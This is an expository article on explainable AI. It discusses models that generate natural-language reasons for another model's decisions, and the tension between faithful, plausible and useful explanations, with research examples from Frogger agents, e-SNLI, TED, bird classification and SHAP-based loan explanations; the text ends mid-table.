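# Models that generate reasons for another model's decisions, and the tension between truthful and useful explanations

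## What an explanation generator does, and what is asked of it

An explanation generator is a trained model that writes, in ordinary language, a reason for another model's decision. Its output is usually a sentence or short paragraph of the kind a person might give, such as "this film review is negative because the writer found the plot dull." The technique belongs to explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people who use the systems or are affected by the decisions.

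A bank might use a model to decide on loan applications. The model, trained on records of past loans, outputs either "grant" or "refuse". An applicant who is refused wants to know why, but the output includes no reason. The bank also has years of letters from when loan officers made these decisions and explained their refusals, so it trains a second model on those letters. Given an application and the word "refuse", the second model writes roughly the letter that an officer would have written.

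Call the first model the target model, *f*. It takes an input *x* (the application) and returns a decision *y*, so *y* = *f*(*x*). The second model is the explainer, *g*, which takes the input and the decision and returns a text *e*:

*e* = *g*(*x*, *y*)

Some explainers also receive *h*, a record of *f*'s internal activity while it processed *x*, so that *e* = *g*(*x*, *y*, *h*). With or without *h*, *e* is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that *g* generates it after the decision and plays no part in the decision itself. A rationale is a reason in ordinary language, of the kind a person would give for the same decision.

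Both models are usually neural networks. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those its builders wanted. For the bank's explainer, the loss is high when the text is unlike the letter that an officer wrote for the same case.

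As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Activations are the most direct view of the target model that *h* can contain. A feature attribution is a coarser view that gives each part of the input a score estimating how much that part contributed to the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the attribution for an input of *n* words as a list of *n* numbers. One way to get these numbers is to delete each word in turn and measure how much the model's output changes.

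In the bank's case, the loss compares the explainer's letters with example letters and has no term for how *f* reached the refusal. Suppose the bank replaced *f* with another model that refuses the same people on different grounds. An explainer that sees only *x* and *y* would keep writing the same letters, and a letter that was true of the old model would now be false.

### Models that explain themselves, and models one can read

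A separate explainer can give the reason for a decision, or the model that made the decision can explain itself. Sun describes the difference using probabilities. With a separate explainer, one set of weights produces the answer *ŷ* from p(*ŷ* | *x*), and another produces the explanation *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*). A self-rationalising model uses a single set of weights to produce both together, from p(*z*, *ŷ* | *x*). Alternatively, the explanation comes first and the answer depends on it, p(*ŷ* | *x*, *z*), as in the step-by-step "chain of thought" that language models write before answering.

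Text generated before the answer may influence it, unlike the bank's letters, without which every refusal would still stand. But Sun warns that even a coherent chain of thought may be a justification for an answer that rests on other factors.

The bank could also do without an explainer by choosing a target model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules about defaults and employment. The rules would then be both the decision procedure and the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who advocates models that are interpretable by design on the grounds that their explanations are more faithful than post-hoc ones. They add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example is attention, a component of language models that gives each input word a weight.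 Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but several studies then cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is *faithful*, or truthful, if it is true of how the target model reached its decision. It is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. It is *useful* if it makes the reader better at a task, such as predicting the target model, catching its errors or contesting a decision. This form of the distinction between faithful and plausible comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who treat helping a person with a task as a third, separate property.

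An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model made its decision, whether or not the reason is a good one. If the bank's model refuses people for their postcode, a faithful letter gives the postcode as the reason, however unfair or irrelevant to repayment that may be. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any readable explanation leaves out most of the model's computation, so there will always be some input on which the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures, which would tell people whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Even a graded measure has to be indirect because, as Sun points out, nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it.

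An explanation with one of the three properties may lack the others. Suppose the target model refused an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the explainer gives her debts as the reason, as most officers did in the past. The letter is plausible but unfaithful, and it is worse than useless to her because she may pay off the debts, apply again and get the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and believes that the reason reflects how the model reasoned. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

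Suppose the model has picked up a quirk in the bank's records. One branch made many bad loans and typed employers' names in capital letters, so the model now refuses applications typed that way. A letter that gave this reason would be faithful, but hardly any applicant would believe it. The bank's auditors would find it the most useful letter, because it points to a fault they can fix.

A true explanation can also be useless. A letter could list the exact contribution of every field in the application, and of every combination of fields, and still give the applicant nothing to act on. A plausible letter can instead be too vague. "Your application does not meet our affordability criteria" sounds right coming from a bank, but it does not help anyone predict the next decision.

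Oddly, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show this. It highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlights are false by design, yet people do better with them because the sensible-looking ones accompany the right answers.

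In the bank example, an explainer might write fluent letters when a refusal is sound and garbled ones when it is a mistake. An officer who rechecked only the garbled letters would catch the mistakes without learning why the model refused anybody. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' better performance is not evidence that the explanations are faithful. Any correlation between how convincing the explanations are and how often the model is right will improve that performance.

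### Plausibility as a stand-in

Plausibility is the easiest of the three to measure. A researcher can ask people to rate explanations, or compute how much a machine's explanation overlaps with one that a person supplied. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of the practice, cites a review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each proposed a new explanation method. Of these, 181 included a quantitative evaluation, and 68 of the 181 measured plausibility, the most common of the review's twelve criteria. In a study of 25 practitioners, 32% chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

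Measuring usefulness, by contrast, requires observing people do a task with and without the explanations. This is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a plausibility score instead. That is a poor substitute because, as the 2023 critique explains, some of the target model's decisions are wrong, and a method selected for plausibility will give convincing reasons for those too. These "misleading explanations", as the critique calls them, raise readers' trust in the decisions that most needed checking. The critique cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which such explanations raised 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

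The critique grants that plausible explanations can help readers understand a single decision. It proposes that developers treat plausibility as an intermediate quantity and optimise the correlation between how convincing an explanation is and how good the decision is. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional highlighter did roughly this, but the critique assumes that the explanations are already reasonably truthful. Nobody has established that for an explainer trained on officers' letters.

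Readers' ratings also cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge this, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation.

### Two older sources of the idea

Separate explainers existed before the neural networks that now generate explanations. Expert systems, which reached conclusions by applying rules supplied by specialists, normally explained themselves with a trace, a cleaned-up record of the steps they had executed. The medical system Mycin answered "why" and "how" questions, and Wick (1994) writes in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* that nearly all later explanation facilities derive from those two queries. A trace was close to faithful because it was drawn from the system's own steps. But Wick and Thompson (1992) complained in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that traces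 suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it.

Their alternative treated explanation as a problem in its own right. A second process takes elements of the system's reasoning, reorganises them, adds knowledge of the subject from elsewhere and builds an account for the reader. Wick distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which the second process presents, and he acknowledged that the two can differ. If the system's strategy was too complicated for a user, the explainer could substitute a more understandable one. He defended this by noting that human experts remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from sources such as textbooks. He suggested that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. Later researchers trained the second process on examples instead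 of programming it. For instance, an explainer for a program that plays the video game Frogger learned from the remarks of human players.

The comparison with human experts is less reassuring than Wick made it sound. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) had already collected evidence that people's accounts of their own decisions are often wrong. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would be a plausible cause, rather than by remembering how they made it. Knit, sheerness and weave seem like more plausible reasons to like stockings than their place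 on the table.

The best support for this came from an experiment in which Nisbett and Bellows showed participants a job applicant's file. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her and then estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file guessed the same influences from a one-line description of each fact. For judgements of intelligence, where everyone has a fair idea of what ought to count, participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For judgements of how likeable she was, participants' estimates correlated −0.31, and observers' guesses were about as inaccurate. People gave true reasons when common opinion about such judgements happened to be correct.

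*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) reports a similar result from choice blindness experiments, in which the experimenter secretly swaps the option a person has chosen and then asks why they chose it. The reasons people gave for choices they had not made differed very little from the reasons they gave for their real choices.

Researchers dispute how far this extends. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. The more serious challenge comes from experiments by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025). In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, they had people choose a hundred times between two homes to rent, or two films, that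 differed on nine attributes. They worked out from the choices how much weight each person gave to each attribute and compared this with what the person reported. The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

Then they showed the same choices to observers and paid them for accuracy. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants knew to watch how they were choosing, and the attributes were in plain view, so the result is weak evidence about influences as odd as an item's position on a table. But it contradicts the claim that observers can always explain a choice as well as the person who made it. People seem to have some knowledge of their own choices that observers lack, and an explainer that sees only the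 application and the refusal is in the observers' position.

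## Learning from people's reasons

An explainer in the observers' position usually learns its reasons from people who explained their own decisions. The best-documented example gives reasons for moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and then over a river by jumping between logs. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues published a first version in 2017 and a second in 2019.

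The target model is an agent, meaning a program that chooses a move, observes the result and chooses again. It learned the game by Q-learning, which uses trial and error to fill in a table with estimates of the reward that will follow each possible move in each situation. The agent plays the move with the highest estimate, so a strictly faithful reason for a move would be that it had the highest estimate. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) lists nearly this sentence among the explanations that such an agent could give. But the same reason is true of every move the agent plays, so people learn nothing from it about a particular move.

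They tried instead to generate what a person would have said after making the same move. They called this "rationalization" and wrote openly that it need not reflect how the agent decided. Their defence, which resembles Wick's, was that people also make up plausible reasons when pressed, yet listeners accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind. They later switched to the term "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses. In the workshop paper *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues still write that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process of an agent".

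### Collecting the reasons

For the first version, 12 people played Frogger while thinking aloud, which gave the researchers 225 moves with a reason attached. That was far too few to train a neural network, so they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produced sentences like the players' and tied each kind of sentence to a kind of situation. They then trained the network on the grammar's output. On new examples, the network's sentence matched the right rule between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common rule scored about 17% to 20%. Ehsan and colleagues call this accuracy, and it shows that the network learned when each kind of sentence is appropriate. But they checked the sentences against a grammar built from players' talk, without using the agent's table.

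Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, did not use the grammar. They modified the game to collect reasons as people played. After a tutorial, the player made a move, and the game paused for 10 seconds, switched on the microphone and prompted the player to explain the move. Speech-recognition software transcribed the answer, which the player could correct immediately. When 14 people tried an early version, they often repeated a move for the same reason, so the researchers added a button that reused the previous explanation. At the end, each player stepped through a full replay of the game and could edit any reason again. Sixty people took part for about 36 minutes each and produced more than 2,000 reasons, which the researchers did not clean by hand.

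Players gave a reason for a move only after making it, so even the training examples are post-hoc explanations. The delay was only a few seconds and the players knew they would be asked, which probably helped. Still, nobody checked whether the reasons players gave were their actual reasons.

### From a board to a sentence

The explainer is an encoder-decoder, a type of network developed for translating between languages. It treats the state of the game as a sentence in one language and the reason as its translation into English. Software first writes the board as a row of symbols, each standing for something like a car or a log, and adds the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left. In the workshop paper, the input is always 261 symbols long.

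The encoder is a recurrent network. It reads the symbols in order and updates a list of 256 numbers after each one. The decoder starts from the result and generates the reason one word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to each of the 1,104 words in its vocabulary, and the chosen word becomes part of the input for the next step. An attention component lets the decoder give more weight to different parts of the board for different words.

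The researchers trained two explainers. One received a focused view, a 7×7 window of squares around the frog, which is all the agent needs to play well. The other received a complete view of the board. While training on the complete view, the researchers replaced each square with a dummy value 20% of the time to stop the network from relying on accidental patterns and make it use all regions of the screen.

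The two explainers produced noticeably different text. For one move to the left, the focused-view explainer gave the reason "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." For the same move, the complete-view explainer's reason was that "the logs and top or not going to reach me in time", followed by a plan to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen". "Law" is presumably "log", which the speech-recognition software misheard often enough for the network to learn the error. "Laws" appears in another published example.

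In a later retrospective, *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Ehsan and Riedl describe the focused view as accurately reflecting what the agent considers. They expected the complete view to draw on information that the agent does not consider. An agent that acts on a 7×7 window cannot have moved left because of a log at the far edge of the screen, but the complete-view explainer could give that as the reason. The focused-view explainer cannot make this mistake, though it can still be wrong about which of the nearby squares mattered.

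### What people thought of the reasons

The 2017 paper includes a small study in which 53 people imagined being stuck under a protective dome while robots fetched their food across a disguised Frogger board. Three robots made identical moves. One gave the explainer's reasons, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed utility values, the numbers by which such an agent ranks its options. Satisfaction differed significantly between all three. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and one felt able to "get into" its mind. They were least satisfied with the robot that displayed utility values, although those values were the only output that showed anything of how the agent chose.

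The 2019 paper reports two larger studies. In the first, 128 people each watched five short videos, each showing a single move. Every video came with three reasons: one from the explainer, one that a player had given and three researchers had picked as the best for that move, and one drawn at random from all the players' reasons. Half the participants saw reasons from the focused-view explainer and half saw reasons from the complete-view one. They rated each reason on a five-point scale for whether it made them confident in the frog's ability, looked human, justified the move and helped them understand the agent's behavior.

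Both explainers beat the random reasons on all four measures, by an estimated 1.90 points. The players' best reasons beat both explainers. The complete-view explainer scored closer to the players than the focused-view one did, partly because participants gave the players' reasons lower marks when they saw them next to complete-view ones. Ehsan and colleagues think participants were rating the three reasons against each other. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how good any reason was by itself.

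Each random reason came from some other moment in a game, so it might mention a log when the frog was on the road, or a jump to the left when the frog had gone forward. The random reasons were also human speech, so beating them shows that the explainer's text suits the board and the move, not just that it is fluent. Ehsan and colleagues claim little more than this. They call the baseline low and say that beating it rules out nonsense.

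The comparison cannot show that the reasons were true of the agent. A random reason fails because it is wrong about the board, which participants could see. To test truth, the researchers would have had to keep the board and the move fixed, vary the agent, and check whether the reason changed. But the moves in the videos came from human players, not an agent, and the researchers fed those moves to the explainer. Participants could judge whether a reason was one they might have given themselves, and some said they rated reasons this way. One asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

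In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two explainers directly. They were asked to imagine a companion robot that had made a mistake, or had done something unexpected, and to say which style of explanation they would want from it. The complete view won easily:

| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
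| Which would you want after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Participants preferred the complete-view explainer, which was free to mention things the agent could not see, by about three to one. They liked its detail and the signs of long-term planning. One said that knowing the agent's plans "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier before it makes them", but the study did not measure whether anyone could. The talk of plans came from people, who do plan when they play Frogger, whereas the Q-learning agent looks up numbers in a table.

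### What the loss rewards

None of this is a defect in the network or a sign that it needed more data. It follows from the loss. Write *s* for the state of the game, *a* for the move, and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₘ for the words of the reason that a player gave. Engineers normally train encoder-decoders of this type to minimise

*L* = − Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁, *s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over all the words and then over all the examples. In other words, the network receives the state, the move and the player's words so far, and it pays a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the player's next word shrinks. If the next word is "car" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the network gave it 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The loss is as low as it can be when the network's probabilities match how often players said each thing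 in that state after that move.

The formula contains a state, a move and some words, but nothing about how the agent chose its move. Training doesn't involve the agent, because even the move *a* is a player's. The agent is involved only afterwards, when someone gives the trained explainer a move that the agent made.

The result is the same as when the bank replaced its model. Suppose one agent jumps forward because its table gives a low value to standing still near a truck, and another jumps forward every third turn regardless of what is on the board. Given the same *s* and *a*, the explainer assigns the same probabilities to the same sentences, so it might say of both moves that the path ahead was clear. That reason could be roughly true of the first agent but is false of the second.

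Such reasons can still be accurate. An agent that loses reward whenever a car hits it will tend to avoid cars, as players do, so a reason about avoiding a car is likely to be near the truth. Similarly, Nisbett and Bellows's participants described their judgements accurately where common opinion was accurate. The explainer is right to the extent that the agent resembles the players. But people most want an explanation when an agent does something a player would not have done, which is when the training data is least useful.

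### Reasons for somebody else's verdict

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provides a far larger collection than two thousand reasons. It adds reasons to an existing set of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair is labelled "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" if it does neither. One pair describes an adult in black holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. Its label is "contradiction", and the reason given is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

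More than 6,000 paid workers wrote the reasons online. Each worker saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed to matter, and then wrote a reason using at least half of them. Unlike the Frogger players, who explained their own choices, these workers justified a label they had been given. The collection therefore records what people think makes a label right, which may have little to do with how a person or a model arrives at it.

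Camburu and colleagues expected careless work, so their web page rejected reasons that were shorter than three words or copied either sentence. Many workers got around this by putting both sentences into a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", which only restates the label. The researchers listed such templates, searched the whole collection for near matches, and had new reasons written for the 11% that matched. They also graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and estimated the remaining error rate at 9.62%. The rate for entailment was 19.55%, partly because workers had an incentive to be brief and often mentioned only one of several necessary points, and partly because there is little to say when the second sentence nearly repeats the first.

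Later users filtered the collection again. *NILE* (2020), a system that generates reasons for these labels, drops every training example whose reason contains either sentence in full, leaving about 532,000 examples.

Filtering removes the worst templates, but the wording still reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from the reason, without the two sentences, and it was right 96.83% of the time. They took advantage of this to build a model that writes a reason first and then bases its label on the reason. Such predictable wording is more of a drawback in a post-hoc explainer, which already has the label and can learn the phrases that go with it, then fill the gaps with words from the input. A reader could then work out the decision from the reason without learning anything about why the model made it.

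Models often guess the labels in this dataset from accidental clues in the second sentence, such as the word "nobody", which tends to mean contradiction. When Camburu and colleagues gave a network only the second sentence, it got 66 out of 100 labels right, but a network trained to write reasons from the same input got only about 7 out of 100 reasons right. They conclude that accidental clues help much less in producing a correct reason than in producing a correct label. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show whether a classifier that comes with a good reason used the reason or the clue.

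Their main model, built with the networks of 2018, has one part that labels the pair and another that writes a reason. Both work from the same list of numbers, so the model is closer to a self-rationalising model than to a separate explainer. The explanation part trained on the loss given above, with the label in place of the move. Its reasons overlapped with the workers' reasons about as much as one worker's did with the others' (22.40 against 22.51) on BLEU, a standard score for how many word sequences two texts share. But when the researchers read the model's reasons for the first 100 test pairs, they found that only 34.68% of the reasons given with a correct label were correct. On a collection with more varied kinds of text, the figure was 1.92%. The model's reasons were worded like the workers' but were correct less often, which a measure based on shared words could not detect. The researchers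 concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this purpose, and the training loss also compares the model's words with the workers'.

In one of their examples, the first sentence describes three young men in hoods standing in a street facing a camera, and in the second they are posing for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral and gave the reason that being in the middle of a street does not mean posing for a picture. Camburu and colleagues comment that the network left out the camera and therefore chose the wrong label. They treat the reason as evidence of what went wrong inside the classifier, which it may be, since the classifier and the part that generates the reason share their input. But the reason also exactly fits the stock pattern for neutral pairs, and a network given the label "neutral" would probably generate something similar whatever had caused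 the label.

### Decision and reason as one label

If the same few reasons keep coming up, a model doesn't need to generate sentences. Hind, Wei and colleagues used this idea to develop TED at IBM (*TED*, 2018). They compare it to training a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through old applications, gives the right decision for each and adds a reason such as "insufficient salary". In time the officer can handle new applications and give the reasons the supervisor taught.

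An ordinary training example consists of an input and a decision, and a TED example adds a reason. In the simplest form of the method, the software merges the decision and the reason into a single label, such as "refuse, insufficient salary" or "refuse, too much debt". Any standard classifier can learn to predict these merged labels, and the software splits each prediction back into a decision and a reason.

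Hind and colleagues had no real dataset with reasons, so they made two. The first contained all 4,520 unfinished positions in tic-tac-toe. A short list of rules supplied the best move for each position and one of four reasons for it: win, block, threaten, or take an empty square. The classifier trained with reasons chose the right move 97.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% when trained without them. It got both the move and the reason right 96.3% of the time.

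The second used about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and recorded whether the applicants later fell behind on payments. A learning algorithm derived two rules from the training data, which the researchers used as the source of reasons. One rule marks an applicant as good if they have at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of 70 or more and a revolving-credit burden of 63 or less. The method requires every reason to agree with its decision, so the researchers changed any real outcome that disagreed with the rules. The rules are right about 72% of the time, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the outcomes were changed. The classifier then predicted the reasons with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this may be artificially high, and it seems to show little more than that a classifier can recover simple rules from data that follows them perfectly.

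The merged label has an advantage over free text because the system can only give reasons that the domain expert listed in advance. An auditor can therefore get a complete list of the grounds on which the system might refuse a loan. Hind and colleagues also suggest that the expert will find an unfair decision harder to justify when writing the training data, so asking for reasons may expose bias early. However, experts may use several names for the same reason, such as "insufficient salary" and "salary too low", and the classifier then treats them as different labels.

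The merged label also prevents the decision and the reason from contradicting each other, since both come from a single prediction, but it does not guarantee that the reason describes how the model decided. "Insufficient salary" is only the name of a class, and the classifier is scored as correct if it predicts that class whenever the expert did, however it does so. If low salaries are concentrated in certain postcodes, it may learn to predict the class from the postcode, and applicants will still read that their salary was insufficient. Hind and colleagues write that the method reproduces a human expert's reasoning and does not try to probe the model's. They think this suits applicants and loan officers better than engineers, and they cite research in which people preferred simple, coherent explanations even to more likely ones.

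Two follow-up papers extended the approach. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) tried other ways of learning decisions and reasons together, on data about chemical odours and skin cancer, and found that in some cases the reasons made the decisions more accurate. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) notes that the method works best when somebody makes the decision and writes the reason at the same time. A loan officer can say why they refused an application, but if the label records that a borrower later defaulted, nobody made a decision, and explaining the default from the application form is itself a hard problem.

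### Reasons written by language models

Language models have since changed both the explainers and their training data. People's reasons are scarce because records of expert decisions seldom include them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) notes that these records usually contain only positions and moves. Many of the reasons that do exist are poor. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) starts from about 25,000 human comments on chess games, taken from classic books and online forums. Its filters discard low-quality comments and those that a chess engine contradicts, for example by rating a praised move as a blunder, which leaves about 10,000. Removing comments that make only a single point leaves 5,000, which a language model rewrites as fluent commentary. The check against the engine improves on the Frogger data,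 which had no check for truth, but a comment that passes it may be right about chess without giving the reason an engine preferred the move.

Other researchers have a language model write the reasons from the start. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, explain the actions of agents that fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and the answers that language models give to exam questions. They told o1-mini, an OpenAI language model, which decision had been made and asked it to explain why. They also asked it to explain randomly chosen wrong decisions. Twelve people rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 4 for how well one could infer the decision from them. Explanations of real decisions averaged 3.53, and explanations of wrong ones averaged 2.26.

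These training reasons are one step further from the agent than the players' reasons were. The Frogger players explained moves they had made themselves, but o1-mini made none of the decisions it explained, and it explained decisions that never happened just as readily.

Yang and colleagues addressed the problem of restated labels by hiding the decision from the explainer. Their explainer, a version of Meta's Llama model, receives the events leading up to a decision and has to write reasoning that points to it. They then tested whether GPT-4o, another language model, could infer the agent's decision from the text. When the explainer had only been trained to imitate o1-mini's explanations, GPT-4o inferred the decision correctly 58.2% of the time in StarCraft. After further training that rewarded text for leading a reader to the actual decision, the figure rose to 76.4%. Some of the texts named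 the decision outright, but the figure was still 74.3% with those words masked, so most of the information was in the reasoning. The drawback of hiding the decision is that when the explainer guesses wrong, its text supports a decision the agent did not make. For example, an early version of the explainer gave reasons for the wrong answer to a medical question.

The agent has more influence here than it had in Frogger, because o1-mini wrote its explanations to fit the agent's decisions and the reward also depends on those decisions. Two agents that behave alike in one situation but differently in others could therefore end up with different explainers, which give different reasons for the same move. But the training still doesn't depend on how the agent chose its moves. It would be the same for two agents that made the same decision in every situation, even if one used a lookup table and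 the other a quite different method.

One can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model why an agent made a move. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested whether three openly available models knew enough to do this. They used seven small worlds, including a slippery frozen lake and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. For worlds of this size, a program called a model checker can calculate the exact chance of success from every position. They asked the models about facts that an explanation of a move would rely on, such as which action is best or whether the goal is still within reach.

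The strongest model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized one 70%, while the smallest did worse than random guessing. Gross and Spieker deliberately chose difficult cases, so the models may do better on ordinary ones. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour in each world. A model could answer them all correctly and still be wrong about why a particular agent did what it did, since that agent may not play well.

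*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for a narrower job. When a user asks about an agent's action, the system picks and runs a suitable analysis tool, which might identify the variables that mattered most or work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The language model then puts the result into words. The Frogger players also supplied the phrasing, but here the content comes from measurements on the agent itself, so two agents that make the same move can get different reasons.

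## What the explainer is shown of the model it explains

An explainer can tell two target models apart only if what it is shown differs between them, so what it is shown limits how truthful its explanations can be. The four levels of access are the target model's input alone, the input and the decision, feature attributions, and the target model's internal state.

### The input alone

An explainer that receives only the input, *e* = *g*(*x*), has no information about what the target model decided. Its text can still be true if the model made the obvious decision for the obvious reasons. If the model did something else, the explainer may give reasons for a decision the model did not make, as Yang and colleagues' explainer did when it predicted the wrong decision.

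Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained an explainer like this in *Generating Visual Explanations* to compare with better-informed ones. Their target model correctly names the species of bird in a photograph 84% of the time. A caption for a photograph of a western grebe might mention a large bird with a white neck and a black back, sitting on water. That caption would also fit a Laysan albatross, so it doesn't explain why the model chose one species over the other.

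### The input and the decision

Their main explainer also receives the name of the species. It learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and five sentences describing the bird in each photograph, written by people who were not asked for reasons. The system begins every explanation with a fixed opening, the species name followed by "because", and then adds a generated description such as "a brown bird with a long neck and a large beak".

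Many of the people's descriptions would fit several species, and an explainer that only imitates them has little incentive to be more specific. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for sentences that identify the species. A second network reads the generated sentence *w̃*, without the photograph, and guesses the species. The reward is the probability that this network gives to the correct species *C*. Training minimises

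*L*ᵣ − *λ* E[*p*(*C* | *w̃*)]

where *L*ᵣ is the usual word-by-word loss, E is the average over sentences that the explainer might generate, and *λ* sets how much the reward counts. Picking a word is an all-or-nothing step, so engineers can't trace the reward back through it to the weights in the usual way. Instead, the software samples a sentence and makes it more probable in proportion to its reward. If mentioning a red eye helps the second network recognise a bronzed cowbird, the explainer learns to mention red eyes.

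The researchers compared five versions to separate the effects of the reward and of knowing the species. CIDEr measures overlap with people's sentences and gives more weight to unusual phrases. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs from best (1) to worst (5).

| What the explainer received | Reward | CIDEr | Bird watchers' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
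| Photograph | No | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| Species | No | 43.8 | 2.92 |
| Photograph and species | No | 44.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph | Yes | 51.9 | 3.22 |
| Photograph and species | Yes | 56.7 | 2.78 |

The reward improved the overlap far more than the species name did. The bird watchers preferred the full version, but its average rank was only slightly better than the 3 expected from random ranking. Their second choice was the version that received only the species, which writes the same sentence for every photograph of a western grebe. A sentence can apparently pass for a good explanation of a decision about a photograph without depending on the photograph.

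The *C* in the reward is the correct species, regardless of the target model's answer. The explainer therefore learned which visible features distinguish one species from another, but it was not rewarded for learning which of them the target model used. It would produce the same sentence about a red eye even if the target model recognised grebes by the water around them.

Giving the explainer the decision also creates a risk that it will invent supporting evidence. When Hendricks and colleagues gave their explainer photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole with the label "painted bunting", a very colourful bird, the sentences for both included colours that were not in the photograph. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a critic that checks whether the features in a sentence are visible in the image. This catches false statements about the bird, but it doesn't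 catch true statements that have nothing to do with the model's decision.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how a model reached its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output. In their example, an introspective explanation says a bird is a western grebe because "filter 2 has a high activation", while a justification says it is one because it has red eyes. They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who don't know how vision models work.

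### Attribution scores turned into prose

Feature attributions are computed from the target model, so two models that refuse the same applicant for different reasons will usually have different attributions. The explainer can therefore report something true that it could not learn from the application and the refusal alone.

Many recent systems use SHAP, which scores each feature by adding it to every possible combination of the other features and averaging the resulting changes in the model's output. The scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4o turn such scores into sentences. For a house-price model, GPT-4o might receive the feature "living area", its value of 2,090 square feet and its contribution of 16,382.07, and write that the living space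 adds about $16,400 to the predicted price.

Suppose the bank tries this. Its target model estimates the chance that an applicant will default. The average is 0.20, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.40. One applicant has these scores:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of yearly income | 45% | +0.22 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | +0.13 |
| Savings | None recorded | −0.08 |
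| Postcode | North district | +0.06 |
| Age of bank account | 1 year | +0.04 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | −0.02 |

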